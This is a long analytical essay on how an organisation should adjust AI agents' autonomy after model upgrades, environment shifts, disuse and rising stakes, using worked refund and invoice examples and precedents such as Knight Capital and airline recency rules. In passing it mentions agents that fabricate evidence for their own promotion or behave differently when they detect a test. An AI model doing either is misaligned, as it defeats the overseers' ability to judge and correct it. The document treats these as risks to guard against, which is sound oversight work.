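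*Recursive Governance* (2026) has the strictest rule. When a provider releases a new model version, the organisation must immediately suspend the affected agent, discard its drift monitor's baseline, and reinstate the agent only after a new validation. The paper allows no waiver for agents in its Tiers 1 and 2. The reason it gives is that a provider's release does not go through the customer's change control, so nothing else would catch it.

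*Soei* proposes replayed tests under which a coding agent would lose its autonomy level after an upgrade only if a measure got worse. One such measure is the share of code-changing episodes that end without any check after the last edit, which was 23.4 per cent in 45 sessions from one developer. A rise in this share after an upgrade would be a warning even if the code still worked.

If an organisation can keep using the old version, testing the new one before switching seems better than suspending the agent, because the agent can keep working during the tests. Suspension makes more sense when the provider has already replaced the model.

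Upgrades are separate events, but an agent's memory can change with every task. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, August 2026), a framework for agents that help run power grids, requires revalidation whenever the memory or set of tools changes. It also requires authorisation for what the tools can do in combination, because tools approved individually can together give an agent new abilities. For example, a refund agent that can read customers' addresses becomes riskier when it can also send email. Zhang, Sun and colleagues predict that an agent's accumulated experience will turn into working practices that nobody approved, without raising an alarm. They say this still needs testing, because the few existing prototypes run on simulators.

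Taken literally, their rule would require an agent that learns from each case to be revalidated constantly. The shop could separate notes about individual orders from general lessons, such as "customers with cracked screens usually deserve a full refund", and let only the general lessons trigger a review. ACCA would instead quarantine a learned change until the system has determined what authority the changed agent should have, though Shajari has not tested that part.

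Memory also complicates upgrades, because the new model works from notes the old one wrote. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) advises testing the new model on the old memory store and completely rebuilding the indexes used to search it.

### When the surroundings change

Weber and Taneja's pilot moved an unchanged agent from familiar topics to a new topic area. A Qwen model answered requests for professional guidance, and a Gemma model scored the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities. The mean score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930. After the shift, however, actionability, meaning whether an answer gave a clear and realistic next step, scored 0.770, and staying within safe professional limits scored 0.870, while the other four qualities must have averaged about 0.985. A trigger based on the mean could easily have missed the two weaker scores.

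The system then switched to generating several answers and combining them when their scores differed enough. Actionability rose to 0.905 and the mean returned to 0.957.

The evidence behind these figures is thin. The drift test used 40 prompts, no person graded the answers, and Weber and Taneja give no confidence intervals. The new topic may simply have been harder. The Gemma judge also ranked the candidate answers, so part of the recovery may come from selecting answers that this judge scores highly.

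Their diagnosis of drift is still useful. If the expert the agent imitates has changed methods, the agent needs new examples. If the agent has got worse, the organisation should roll it back and review more of its work. If the scoring criteria have changed, someone has to rescore the old record. The old scores are an unreliable guide in all three cases, even though the agent is at fault only in the second.

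In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital's AI committee switched off the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The committee did so because of spurious alerts, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter whose signatories include the committee's chair. The COVID-19 pandemic had changed who was in the hospital and, with it, the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

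The first warning came from nurses, who complained of too many sepsis alerts. Michigan then paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, according to Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9 per cent three weeks before the first case to 21 per cent three weeks after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43 per cent even though the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. The share had stayed between 9 and 10 per cent in the eight weeks before the first case, so a count of alerts could have shown that something had changed.

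The count could not have shown that the model was wrong. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. The committee still had good reason to act, because the old evidence came from a different mix of patients.

The case is an imperfect precedent for agents because the model only advised clinicians and had earned little trust before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined 38,455 stays at the same hospital system from December 2018 to October 2019 and concluded that the model predicted sepsis poorly. A later study of nine hospitals, described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, examined why the model's performance varied between hospitals. Because of this variation, a good record at one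 site is weak support for autonomy at another.

Most shifts are smaller than a pandemic. Finlayson and colleagues mention a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner and technician had produced the image. They also warn that a routine update to a records system can change what a field means. An agent that reads a company database faces the same risk.

### What detectors miss

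*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the usual way of flagging unfamiliar input is fundamentally flawed, so such software may be an unreliable trigger for voiding an agent's track record. The usual method trains a model on familiar data and then examines the model's uncertainty or internal features, which does not test whether a new input comes from a different source. The mismatch is especially clear when the input belongs to a category the model has never seen.

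Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar input would have missed the shop's policy change, because customers wrote the same kinds of message as before and only the right answer changed. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) divides a shift into an observable and an unobservable part and finds that established methods deal only with the observable one.

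The shop can see when the mix of refunds changes and adjust for it. Suppose the agent gets 0.5 per cent of late-parcel refunds wrong and 5.5 per cent of damaged-goods refunds. If damaged goods make up 20 per cent of the work, the overall error rate is 1.5 per cent. If a supplier switches to flimsier packaging and the share rises to 60 per cent, the expected error rate becomes 3.5 per cent, although the agent is no worse at either task. This calculation fails if the damaged-goods claims themselves have changed, for instance because more of them are fraudulent. For such hidden shifts, Lin and colleagues calculate how bad performance could get at a given strength of shift, but someone still has to judge what strength is plausible.

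A detector can also raise too many false alarms. Suppose five of the shop's 5,000 monthly refunds are unfamiliar, and the detector catches four of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Staff would receive 54 alarms a month, only four of them real. Demoting the agent after any single alarm would keep it permanently demoted. A sudden rise in alarms is a better signal, but even then a review or a larger sample of checks is a more sensible first response than demotion.

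The balance between misses and false alarms is easy to set badly. Marín and Chaudhary say they would rather accept false alarms than overlook a risk, but their threshold-setting method assigns a penalty of 2 to a false positive and 1 to a false negative, which favors overlooking risks. They have not yet tested the method on data.

Many important changes do not need a detector, because someone in the organisation decides on them. The shop could block publication of a new returns policy until someone suspends the agent's permission to issue refunds without approval. It would then need detectors, audits and complaints mainly to catch changes that nobody announces, such as a new kind of fraud.

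### How much of an old record can carry over?

If every change voided the track record, frequent model releases could keep an agent from ever earning much autonomy. Under Bara's promotion rule, an agent would need at least 16 weeks to reach the second-highest tier. If a new model arrived every four months and voided the record, the agent would hold that tier for about a week each time and never reach the highest. Organisations would be tempted to keep outdated models or waive the rule.

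*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* lists three responses to an agent that has changed through learning, which would also suit an upgrade. The organisation can restrict the agent to a sandbox, recommendations or approved actions until new evidence arrives. It can keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies. Or it can leave the agent's authority unchanged if the existing evidence explicitly covers the changed version. The last two save more work, but they require the organisation to know what each piece of evidence covers. Every checked outcome in the record therefore needs a label with the model, prompt, tools, memory and business rules in use at the time.

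What the shop can reuse depends on what changed:

| Change | What the shop can reuse | What it needs again |
|---|---|---|
| Model or prompt | Checked cases and their right answers | The agent's results on those cases |
| Tools | Checked cases and their right answers | The agent's results, plus tests of the tools in combination |
| Memory | Checked cases whose answers are not in the memory | The agent's results on those cases |
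| Returns policy | Cases that the new policy treats in the same way | Right answers for all other cases |
| Mix of customers | Error rates for kinds of case that have not changed | Checks on new kinds of case |
| Fraudsters' tactics | Error rates on honest claims | Tests with the new tactics |

After a model upgrade, the shop can run the new version on its 2,000 old cases, with the payment system disconnected. Staff have already settled on answers to compare the results with, so nobody has to judge those cases again. After a policy change, the same test would count the agent as correct for following the old rules, so staff must first correct the stored answers.

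The shop can also learn from recent cases that nobody has checked. It runs both versions on them and has staff look only at the disagreements. Whenever the new version is wrong, either the old version was wrong too or the new one has broken a case that the old one got right. This gives an upper limit on the new error rate:

p_new ≤ p_old + d

Here d is the share of cases that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the two versions agree on 2,940 of 3,000 refunds, and staff find 15 such cases among the other 60. Then d is 0.5 per cent. If the old version's error rate was 1.5 per cent, the new version's should be no more than about 2 per cent, plus a margin for sampling error. Staff get this limit by examining 60 cases instead of 3,000. The shortcut works only if the old error rate still holds for these refunds, so it suits a change of model but not a change of policy.

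Routine cases will dominate any replay unless someone deliberately selects unusual ones. Zhang and colleagues want promotion to depend on evidence from rare operating conditions, not on accumulated running hours. The agent also must not supply that evidence itself. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes suspending a grant when the agent or its context moves outside set bounds, then raising authority again only on evidence and never above a fixed ceiling. According to the paper, this evidence check is not a security control if the agent can fabricate the evidence.

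Replay can also mislead because an agent that can tell a test from real work may behave differently in each, a problem Shajari raises about evaluations in general. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a medical model in a new setting before clinicians see its output. The shop could similarly let the upgraded agent propose refunds on live cases for a week without paying them, then check a larger share than usual once payments resume.

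## Should authority lapse when it goes unused?

Suppose the shop stops selling gift cards in March and starts again in September. Its refund agent has handled no gift-card refunds for six months, but it still has permission to pay them. A member of staff would be rusty after that long away from a task, but a model's behaviour depends on its weights, a set of numbers that doesn't change while the model is unused. Given the same request, instructions and tools, it will do in September what it did in March, apart from ordinary variation between runs.

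The model's environment does change. By September the payment provider may have changed its software, the order database may use new field names, and fraudsters may have found a trick with gift cards. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) lists similar risks for skills, the add-on packages of code and instructions that give an agent new abilities. Vulnerabilities stay unpatched, the skill gradually becomes incompatible with the software that runs the agent, and the other packages it relies on become outdated.

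Busy agents can develop the same faults, but people notice them sooner. If the payment provider changes its software, a busy agent's refunds start to fail the same day and someone notices. An idle agent's first failure comes months later, with a real customer. Disuse matters mainly because it removes the observations that would have revealed the fault. An agent that works every day without anyone checking its results has much the same problem, so the period before authority lapses should start from the last checked outcome rather than the last action.

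### Nine idle years at Knight Capital

In August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million through a trading function it had stopped using in 2003. The function was ordinary software, not an AI agent, but it shows how authority can remain in place when it goes unused. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

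The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A counter stopped it once it had filled the original order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the system and did not retest the function. Nobody was using the function, but it remained on the live servers. In July 2012 Knight installed a new program that reused the old function's on-switch, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. On 1 August that server received 212 customer orders, ran the old function and kept sending orders without a limit, which led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

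If Knight had still been using the function in 2005, the misplaced counter would probably have shown up with the first order. Because nobody ran it, the fault stayed hidden for seven years while the code kept its access to the market. The SEC also found that Knight had no written procedure for testing unused code on its live servers.

Knight no longer needed the function and should have removed it. The same may be true of many idle agents. Token Security, a company that sells identity security, found that nobody had ever used 65.4 per cent of agentic chatbots, although their credentials still worked, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026). Such agents have no track record to go out of date, but an attacker who steals their credentials can still use them. An agent that the organisation expects to need again is a harder case.

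### Two published decay formulas

Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes a system in which audits determine how much money an agent may commit. The scores from an audit then shrink with time:

R_eff = R̂ × e^(−λΔt)

R̂ is the agent's score at its last audit, Δt is the time since then, and λ is the rate of decay. The agent's weakest score determines which tier of permissions it holds. Without a new audit, the agent drops through the tiers to the lowest.

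Bhardwaj applies the same curve to trust in a skill, counting time from the skill's last update. The default decay rate is 0.01 per day, so trust halves about every 69 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.01).

Neither rate comes from measurements of agents. Baxi gives no value for λ and acknowledges that the scheme still needs a simulation or pilot. Bhardwaj cites evidence that neglected open-source packages are more likely to contain unpatched vulnerabilities after three to six months. That evidence supports some decline in trust, but a half-life of 40 or 150 days would fit it about as well.

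An exponential curve falls fastest at the start, so Baxi is also wrong to describe it as falling slowly at first and then accelerating. At Bhardwaj's rate, a score of 1 loses 0.26 in the first 30 days, 0.19 in the next 30 and 0.14 in the 30 after that. An organisation that wants to trust recent audits almost fully needs a different curve, or a grace period before the decay begins.

Because permissions come in steps, either formula works in practice as an expiry date. Bhardwaj's trust levels start at scores of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. A skill with a perfect score drops out of the top level after 29 days, and one that starts at 0.80 drops out within a week. After 139 days the perfect skill falls into the level named "unsigned", although it still has its author's signature.

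Neither formula measures disuse. Under Bhardwaj's formula, a skill that thousands of people run every day decays as quickly as one that nobody runs. Baxi uses time since the last audit, which is closer to what matters for an idle agent because the audit was the last time anyone checked the agent.

### How much is an old record worth?

Shrinking an agent's score over time confuses its ability with what people know about it. After 207 days, or three half-lives, a success rate of 99 per cent would shrink to 12 per cent, wrongly implying that the agent now fails most of the time. It makes more sense to discount the number of cases behind the score. After three half-lives, 300 runs without a failure would count as 37.5. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate would then rise from 1 per cent to 8 per cent. The agent may be as good as ever, but the old record no longer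 rules out a higher failure rate.

Discounting weakens a larger record less. The refund agent's 2,000 proposals with 30 corrections would shrink to the equivalent of 250 with about four. The observed success rate stays at 98.5 per cent, and the Wilson lower bound falls only from 97.9 to 96.1 per cent. But discounting also reduces the weight of failures, so the shop has to make sure that a demoted agent cannot regain its autonomy by waiting.

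Discounting also assumes that every month destroys a fixed share of the evidence. In reality, a record may stay accurate until the day something relevant changes and then lose most of its value at once. A simple model of this uses the monthly chance h of an unseen change, the failure rate p₀ before it and the failure rate p₁ after it. After m idle months:

expected failure rate = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) × (1 − (1 − h)^m)

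Suppose such a change has a 5 per cent chance of happening each month and would raise the failure rate from 0.5 to 10 per cent. After six months, there is a 26 per cent chance that it has happened (1 − 0.95⁶), and the expected failure rate is about 3 per cent.

| Time without a check | Clean runs left of 300 | Upper bound on failure rate | Chance of an unseen change | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
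| None | 300 | 1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 3 months | 120 | 2.5% | 14% | 1.9% |
| 6 months | 48 | 6% | 26% | 3.0% |
| 12 months | 8 | 32% | 46% | 4.9% |

Discounting eventually leaves no evidence, while the change model levels off at 10 per cent, the failure rate after a change. The table does not show that either method is stricter, because the upper bound and the expected rate are different quantities.

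The change model's inputs are also easier to estimate. If a firm remembers three changes in the past five years that affected the agent and went unnoticed at first, the monthly chance of such a change is 5 per cent. If the firm cuts that chance to 1 per cent by catching more changes as they happen, the expected failure rate after six months falls to about 1.1 per cent. A firm with good change control can therefore leave an idle agent's permissions in place for longer.

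The 3 per cent figure is an average of two possibilities in this model. The agent fails 0.5 per cent of the time if nothing has changed and 10 per cent of the time if something has. A short test can usually tell these apart. If the agent handles 30 test cases without a failure, the chance that something has changed drops from 26 per cent to under 2 per cent, and the expected failure rate falls to about 0.7 per cent. If it fails once in the 30, the chance is about 28 per cent, close to where it started, so it makes sense to run more cases.

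An agent can thus regain autonomy that lapsed through disuse with far less evidence than it needed to earn it, because the old record still counts if nothing has changed. It should also need less evidence than an agent demoted for failures, because those failures are evidence that the agent got worse. But a short run of clean cases is enough only if any change would have raised the failure rate a lot. If a change would have raised it only to 2 per cent, the shop would learn little from 30 clean cases, which would reduce the chance of a change from 26 per cent to 19 per cent.

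### Testing equipment that rarely has to work

Chemical plants have a similar problem with emergency shutdown systems. A valve that should close when pressure gets too high may stand open for years, and if it has stuck, normal operation won't reveal it. Operators therefore run *proof tests*, which exercise the equipment to find hidden faults. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* that the chance of an undetected dangerous fault grows until a test reveals it and someone repairs the equipment.

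If such faults arise at a low, constant rate λ, the chance that one is present at time t after a test is roughly λt. With a test every T, the chance climbs from zero to λT and then starts again, so the average is:

average chance of an undetected fault ≈ λT/2

HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* applies this to an imaginary valve with 0.016 dangerous faults a year and a full test every four years. The average chance that the valve fails when the plant needs it is 0.016 × 4 ÷ 2, or 0.032.

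If the refund agent has a 5 per cent chance of an unseen change each month, testing it every six months leaves an average chance of about 15 per cent that a change has gone undetected. The shop would have to test every two months to keep that average at 5 per cent. The average also understates the risk just before a test, when the chance is about twice as high.

The valve example has a second part that applies closely to agents. A quick test every three months can detect some of the valve's faults, which account for 0.009 of the 0.016 a year. The other faults still have to wait for the full test:

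(0.009 × 0.25 ÷ 2) + (0.007 × 4 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.015

The quick test cuts the average chance of failure by more than half. Running it every hour would barely lower the average further, because the faults it cannot detect keep it at 0.014 or above.

Replaying old refunds with the payment system disconnected is a partial test of the same kind. It can reveal a change in the model's behaviour, but it can't show that the payment provider now expects dates in another format, or that fraudsters have a new trick. The shop would do better to add a £1 refund to its own account and a few invented frauds to the test than to replay the old cases more often.

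HSE's arithmetic needs care when applied to software. A manufacturer can estimate how often a valve sticks using data from many similar valves that fail independently, but changes around an agent tend to arrive together, as when a provider updates several services in one release, and few organisations have counted such changes. The formula is still useful for choosing a first test interval, which the organisation can shorten if tests keep finding faults.

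### Recency rules for people and airlines

Many professions require recent practice. For U.S. aviation, the federal regulations published online in the eCFR include *§ 61.57 Recent flight experience* for pilots in general, *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* for airline crews, and *§ 204.7 Revocation for dormancy* for airlines as companies.

| Who | What keeps the permission alive | What lapses | How it comes back |
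|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with passengers | Three take-offs and three landings in 90 days | Carrying passengers | Three take-offs and landings without passengers, or in an approved simulator |
| Pilot flying by instruments | Six approaches and other set tasks in six months | Flying in poor visibility | The same tasks in simulated conditions; after a further six months, only a proficiency check |
| Airline pilot | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Serving as required crew | Three supervised take-offs and landings, one with a simulated engine failure |
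| Airline | Some flights within a year | Authority to operate | New evidence of fitness, or a sworn statement that nothing has changed, and an official decision |

Several features of these rules would suit agents. A pilot who has not flown for 91 days keeps the licence and loses only the right to carry passengers. The pilot can regain that right by flying alone, which puts no passengers at risk. Similarly, an agent whose permission has lapsed could go on proposing refunds for staff to approve. The rules also set separate limits for separate tasks, so landings by day do not count towards flying passengers at night. An airline pilot's retest includes an engine failure, which three ordinary landings would not test.

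The number of days has much weaker support. Main and Anderson (2023), in *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, looked for evidence behind the equivalent rules for health workers. They found 12 relevant studies, all of moderate or low quality, and no agreement on how long a person can be away before needing an assessment. The only objective support for a minimum amount of practice was an unpublished 1994 study of nurses in Texas.

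Main and Anderson describe an older study that tested 62 American doctors who wanted to return to work. Fifteen were ready with little or no retraining, 43 needed a structured course and four needed to repeat hospital training. Longer absences predicted worse results, but a single time limit would have treated the 15 and the four alike. Main and Anderson suggest letting people return to simpler work first and take on complex work after an assessment on the job.

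Three landings help to maintain a pilot's skill and also show that the pilot still has it. A fixed model gains nothing from practice, so using an agent every 90 days achieves nothing unless someone checks the results. Agents are easier to test than pilots, though. The shop can run hundreds of cases in an afternoon, and one test covers every copy with the same model, instructions and tools, whereas each pilot has to land an aircraft. But a doctor back from leave can ask colleagues what has changed, while an agent will apply the old returns policy until someone gives it the new one.

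The airline rule is a closer match because it concerns evidence about an organisation more than any one person's skill. A shop could likewise require a manager to sign a list confirming that the model, tools and business rules have not changed since the agent last passed a test. That would be quick, but it would cover only changes the manager knows about. Recency rules like those for pilots are better suited to the staff who supervise the agent, since their skills do fade.

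### An expiry date or a test on next use?

Expiry by date works even if nobody notices a change. Browser makers and the companies that issue website certificates have relied on this argument. A certificate confirms that a website controls its domain name. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum life of a certificate in stages, from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Twenty-five issuers and all four voting browser makers supported it, and nobody voted against.

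According to the ballot, a certificate describes the facts on the day it is issued, and these become less reliable over time. Issuers can revoke a bad certificate early, but revocation depends on several parties acting and often fails, while browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. Expiry is likely to be more reliable than revocation inside a company too, because withdrawing an agent's permission depends on someone remembering that the permission exists.

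The CA/Browser Forum also limits the age of the evidence behind a certificate. By 2029, issuers will need to have checked control of the domain within the previous 10 days, so they cannot keep renewing certificates based on an old check. An agent's permission likewise needs both an expiry date and a limit on the age of its evidence. If a manager can renew the permission every month by citing last year's test, the expiry date ends only the permissions that everyone has forgotten.

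Short expiry periods work well for certificates because software can renew them without bothering anyone. When people have to renew permissions themselves, they get more requests, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too many requests cause fatigue and lead people to grant broad approvals that the system remembers. Expiry dates also work badly for rare tasks. If an agent prepares a tax return once a year, a 90-day permission would expire before each return, and testing the agent every quarter in between would be wasted effort.

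For a yearly task like a tax return, testing the agent just before each use is better than testing it every quarter. It takes a quarter as many tests and leaves almost no time for an unseen change between the test and the work, whereas quarterly testing can leave up to three months. But if this is the only safeguard, credentials stay live between uses, as they did at Knight Capital.

The two methods combine well. In Baxi's scheme, an agent whose score has decayed too far must pass a new audit when it next asks for access. If it passes, the decay starts over. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar split for agents that run on a schedule. The owner signs a standing delegation with fixed limits and a hard expiry date, but this cannot authorise any action directly. Before each run, the system issues short-lived authority under the current rules, so an intruder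 who arrives between runs finds little to use. The organisation would still have to add a test of whether the agent works, because loading the current rules does not check this.

The refund shop could let permission for gift-card refunds lapse after 60 days without a checked outcome. When sales resume in September, the agent would work through 30 stored cases, then propose its first few live refunds for approval. The permission would also keep lapsing during normal trade, because checking 5 per cent of 40 gift-card refunds a year means only two checks. To prevent this, the shop would need to check at least six a year, spread evenly, or choose a longer limit.

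Emergency agents need to be tested on the kind of schedule that chemical plants use. If an agent restores a company's systems after an outage, letting its authority lapse would remove it just when the company needs it, and nobody will want to wait for a test during the outage. HSE's rule of thumb is that the test interval multiplied by the rate of real demands should be much less than one. An agent needed about once every two years would satisfy this with quarterly tests (0.5 demands per year × 0.25 years = 0.125), provided the tests include the conditions of a real outage.

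## How should higher stakes change what an agent may do alone?

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay suppliers' invoices. Most are for about $400, and the agent pays them without approval. Then the company starts buying machinery, and the agent also receives invoices for $40,000. Even if it reads these just as accurately, paying one wrongly costs about a hundred times as much. A staff check that would waste time on the small invoices may be well worth it on the large ones.

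### When does a review pay for itself?

The answer depends on four quantities: the probability p that the agent gets a payment wrong, the loss L if it does, the cost c of a review, and the *catch rate* d, the share of wrong payments that the reviewer stops. Without review, the company expects to lose p × L per payment. With review, it expects to lose c + p × (1 − d) × L. Review is cheaper when:

p × d × L > c

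A review is therefore worth its cost only when the loss from an error would exceed c ÷ (p × d). If a review costs $5 of staff time (c), the agent gets 0.1 per cent of payments wrong (p) and the reviewer stops 80 per cent of errors (d), the threshold is $5 ÷ (0.001 × 0.8), or $6,250.

The reasoning is much older than AI agents. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces a simpler version, which assumes that review catches every error, back to 1977. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that remain after review. Its condition reduces to the one above if the reviewer removes a share d of the errors and adds none.

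Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, reach the same conclusion for automation in general. They write expected loss as the chance of a failure, times the chance that the failure leads to harm, times the severity of the harm. Review makes a failure less likely to lead to harm, and they show that the cheapest level of automation falls as severity rises.

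Few companies can be confident that an agent's failure rate is as low as 0.1 per cent. If the invoice agent's record consists of 300 clean payments, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 per cent on its failure rate. The threshold then drops to $625 because the company knows less about the agent, even though the agent is the same.

Using the upper bound is deliberately cautious. If all failure rates seemed equally likely beforehand, 300 clean payments would imply an average rate of about 0.33 per cent and a threshold of about $1,900. A company that wants the lowest average cost could use that threshold, while one more worried about checking too little would use $625. The $40,000 invoices need review under either threshold.

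### What if the reviewer is weak?

With the failure rate at 1 per cent and the cost of a review at $5, the catch rate makes a large difference:

| Catch rate | Largest loss to leave unreviewed | Expected cost of a payment with $5,000 at stake, if reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $625 | $15 |
| 40% | $1,250 | $35 |
| 10% | $5,000 | $50 |

Without review, the same payment has an expected cost of $50. A reviewer who stops 10 per cent of errors saves the company $5, which is only as much as the review costs. The threshold rises to $5,000 because the reviewer now catches so few errors. The agent is no safer than before, so the higher threshold does not justify giving it more autonomy.

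A better response is to improve the fallback. Suppose phoning the supplier to confirm the bank details costs $50 and stops 95 per cent of errors, while the $5 review stops 80 per cent. The call is worth the extra $45 once the loss from an error exceeds $30,000 ($45 ÷ (0.01 × 0.15)). For still larger losses, there may be no check that is good enough. On a $1 million payment, a reviewer who stops 80 per cent of errors leaves an expected loss of $2,000. If the agent saves only an hour of work on each payment of that size, the company should ban it from handling them.

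Reviewers can also spoil correct work. If the agent is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time and a spoiled payment costs as much as a missed error, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors helps only if they spoil fewer than about one correct payment in 1,250. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tested language models as reviewers on 96 artificial tasks. With broad power to overrule, one model corrected 2 results and spoiled 7 correct ones, while another corrected 6 and spoiled 4. Those results are weak evidence about accounts staff, but they show why a company should measure the harm its reviewers do as well as their catch rate.

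### Where the threshold breaks down

The calculation compares averages over many actions, so it works only for losses that the company can absorb. If the failure rate were one in a million, the threshold would be $6.25 million, even for a company with $2 million in the bank. Such a company needs a ceiling that no track record can raise. Reversibility matters for the same reason. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, calls it the most important criterion for autonomy because it "converts an error into a cost". A mistaken payment may cost $50 to put right if the bank can recall it, but it costs the full amount if the bank cannot.

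Small losses can also add up, but this alone does not break the formula, because a thousand small payments carry a thousand times the expected loss of one and take a thousand times as much work to review. The problem arises when someone can exploit the same weakness repeatedly. *The Autonomy Gradient*, a blog post by pravitech, describes an agent that could pay refunds under $500. One customer repeatedly requested $480 and received more than $1,900 in under two hours on a Friday, and nobody noticed until Monday. Each refund was within the limit, but a cap on each customer's total would have stopped the repeated payments. The post gives no company name or source, so the story is best treated as an illustration.

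Orders that each pass a check can also add up to more risk than a company accepts. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents at a company willing to risk $250,000 a day. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and a price alert made them all want to buy at once. Every order passed its own check, yet the company exceeded its daily limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. The same checks had been safe with ten agents, but with a thousand, exposure reached 48 times the limit.

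The proposed remedy is a shared budget. Before an order goes out, the system reserves a cautious estimate of what the company could not recover, and it refuses any order that would take the total over the limit. This kept every run within tolerance. A circuit breaker that reacted to losses did worse, because it stopped the agents only after they had committed the money. When its information was delayed, losses reached 2.2 times the limit.

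The budget has drawbacks too. It let through only 14 per cent of the orders in the rush, and later orders had to wait until it renewed. It also depended on accurate estimates. When the price shock cut the recoverable share of an order from 75 to 25 per cent, losses exceeded the limit in 59 per cent of runs while the recorded total still looked safe.

A single agent's errors may cluster as well. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's earlier errors helped predict later ones in two sets of agent records. The evidence is preliminary, because one test contained only 52 errors and the labels were provisional. But if an error raised the invoice agent's failure rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent for the rest of the day, the threshold should fall from $6,250 to $625 for the same period.

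Companies may also underestimate the loss L by leaving out other people's losses. Suppose a wrongly cancelled order costs the company $200 and its customer $5,000. If the threshold for review is $625, a company that counts only its own loss would let the agent cancel orders alone, even though the full loss of $5,200 calls for review. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) puts actions that bind an outside party in the most restricted class whatever their monetary value, because the company cannot undo someone else's obligation on its own.

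For the largest losses, no feasible track record is long enough to justify letting an agent act alone. If a review costs $5 and catches 80 per cent of failures, an agent could take actions that each risk $10 million without review only if it failed less than once in 1.6 million actions. Establishing this would take about 4.8 million actions without a failure, or 13 years at 1,000 a day, and the model would have changed long before then.

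Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisit their earlier argument that nobody can demonstrate the extremely low failure rates demanded of some aircraft software before it flies. The honest choices are to deploy with limited confidence, not to deploy, or to openly accept a laxer requirement as a decision about risk. They add that faster computers allow longer tests, but doubts then shift to whether the tests can be trusted. A company whose agent would need such a low failure rate cannot let it earn permission to act alone through good behaviour on small tasks. The company has to make the action less dangerous or keep it away from the agent.

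### Tying permission to severity

A single threshold treats all payments of the same size alike, although some invoices are clear and others ambiguous. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a rule that takes this into account. Their *delegation envelope* is the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action a belongs in it if the system is confident enough that four conditions hold: the action matches the request, rests on permitted evidence, follows an approved procedure and lies within the agent's authority. In symbols:

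Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R(a))

R(a) is the severity of the action, and α is the required confidence, which never falls as severity rises. In the paper's example, an agent rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may hold a new fare without asking only if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the extra cost is at most $200. Even an excellent itinerary fails the test if the agent relied on an outdated travel policy.

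The proposal is conceptual, and Armesto and Kolb do not say how steeply α should rise. A possible answer follows from the review threshold. If the confidence score is the chance that an action is right, the agent should act alone when that chance is at least 1 − c ÷ (d × L). With a $5 review (c) and an 80 per cent catch rate (d), the agent would need to be 99 per cent confident when $625 is at stake (L), 99.9 per cent at $6,250 and 99.99 per cent at $62,500.

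Such precision is hard to obtain. Checking that a score of 99.99 per cent is accurate would take about 30,000 cases without an error. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of business agents, found that changing the threshold had an effect only at the confidence levels the agents reported. If an agent never reports a confidence between 95 and 100 per cent, a threshold cannot pick out the cases where it is 99 per cent likely to be right.

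Tomašev and colleagues base an agent's permissions on the stakes of the task. For routine, reversible tasks, the agent can have standing permission based on its reputation or a safety certificate. For high-stakes tasks, it gets access only when needed and for the duration of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. These *risk-adaptive permissions* are meant to prevent an outsider from tricking an agent into misusing valid credentials. A confidence requirement gives little protection against this, because a deceived agent may be very confident.

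The two proposals can be combined. The invoice agent could have standing permission to pay small invoices when its confidence is high enough. For a $40,000 invoice, someone would first confirm the bank details, and the agent would then receive a token that works only for that supplier and amount.

Chen's system decides in advance what happens when an agent may not carry out an action itself. Before each action, it estimates the possible loss and checks whether a reserve budget can cover it. If not, it substitutes a safer step:

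| What the agent wants to do | What happens if the budget cannot cover it |
|---|---|
| Change a record | The system shows the change without applying it |
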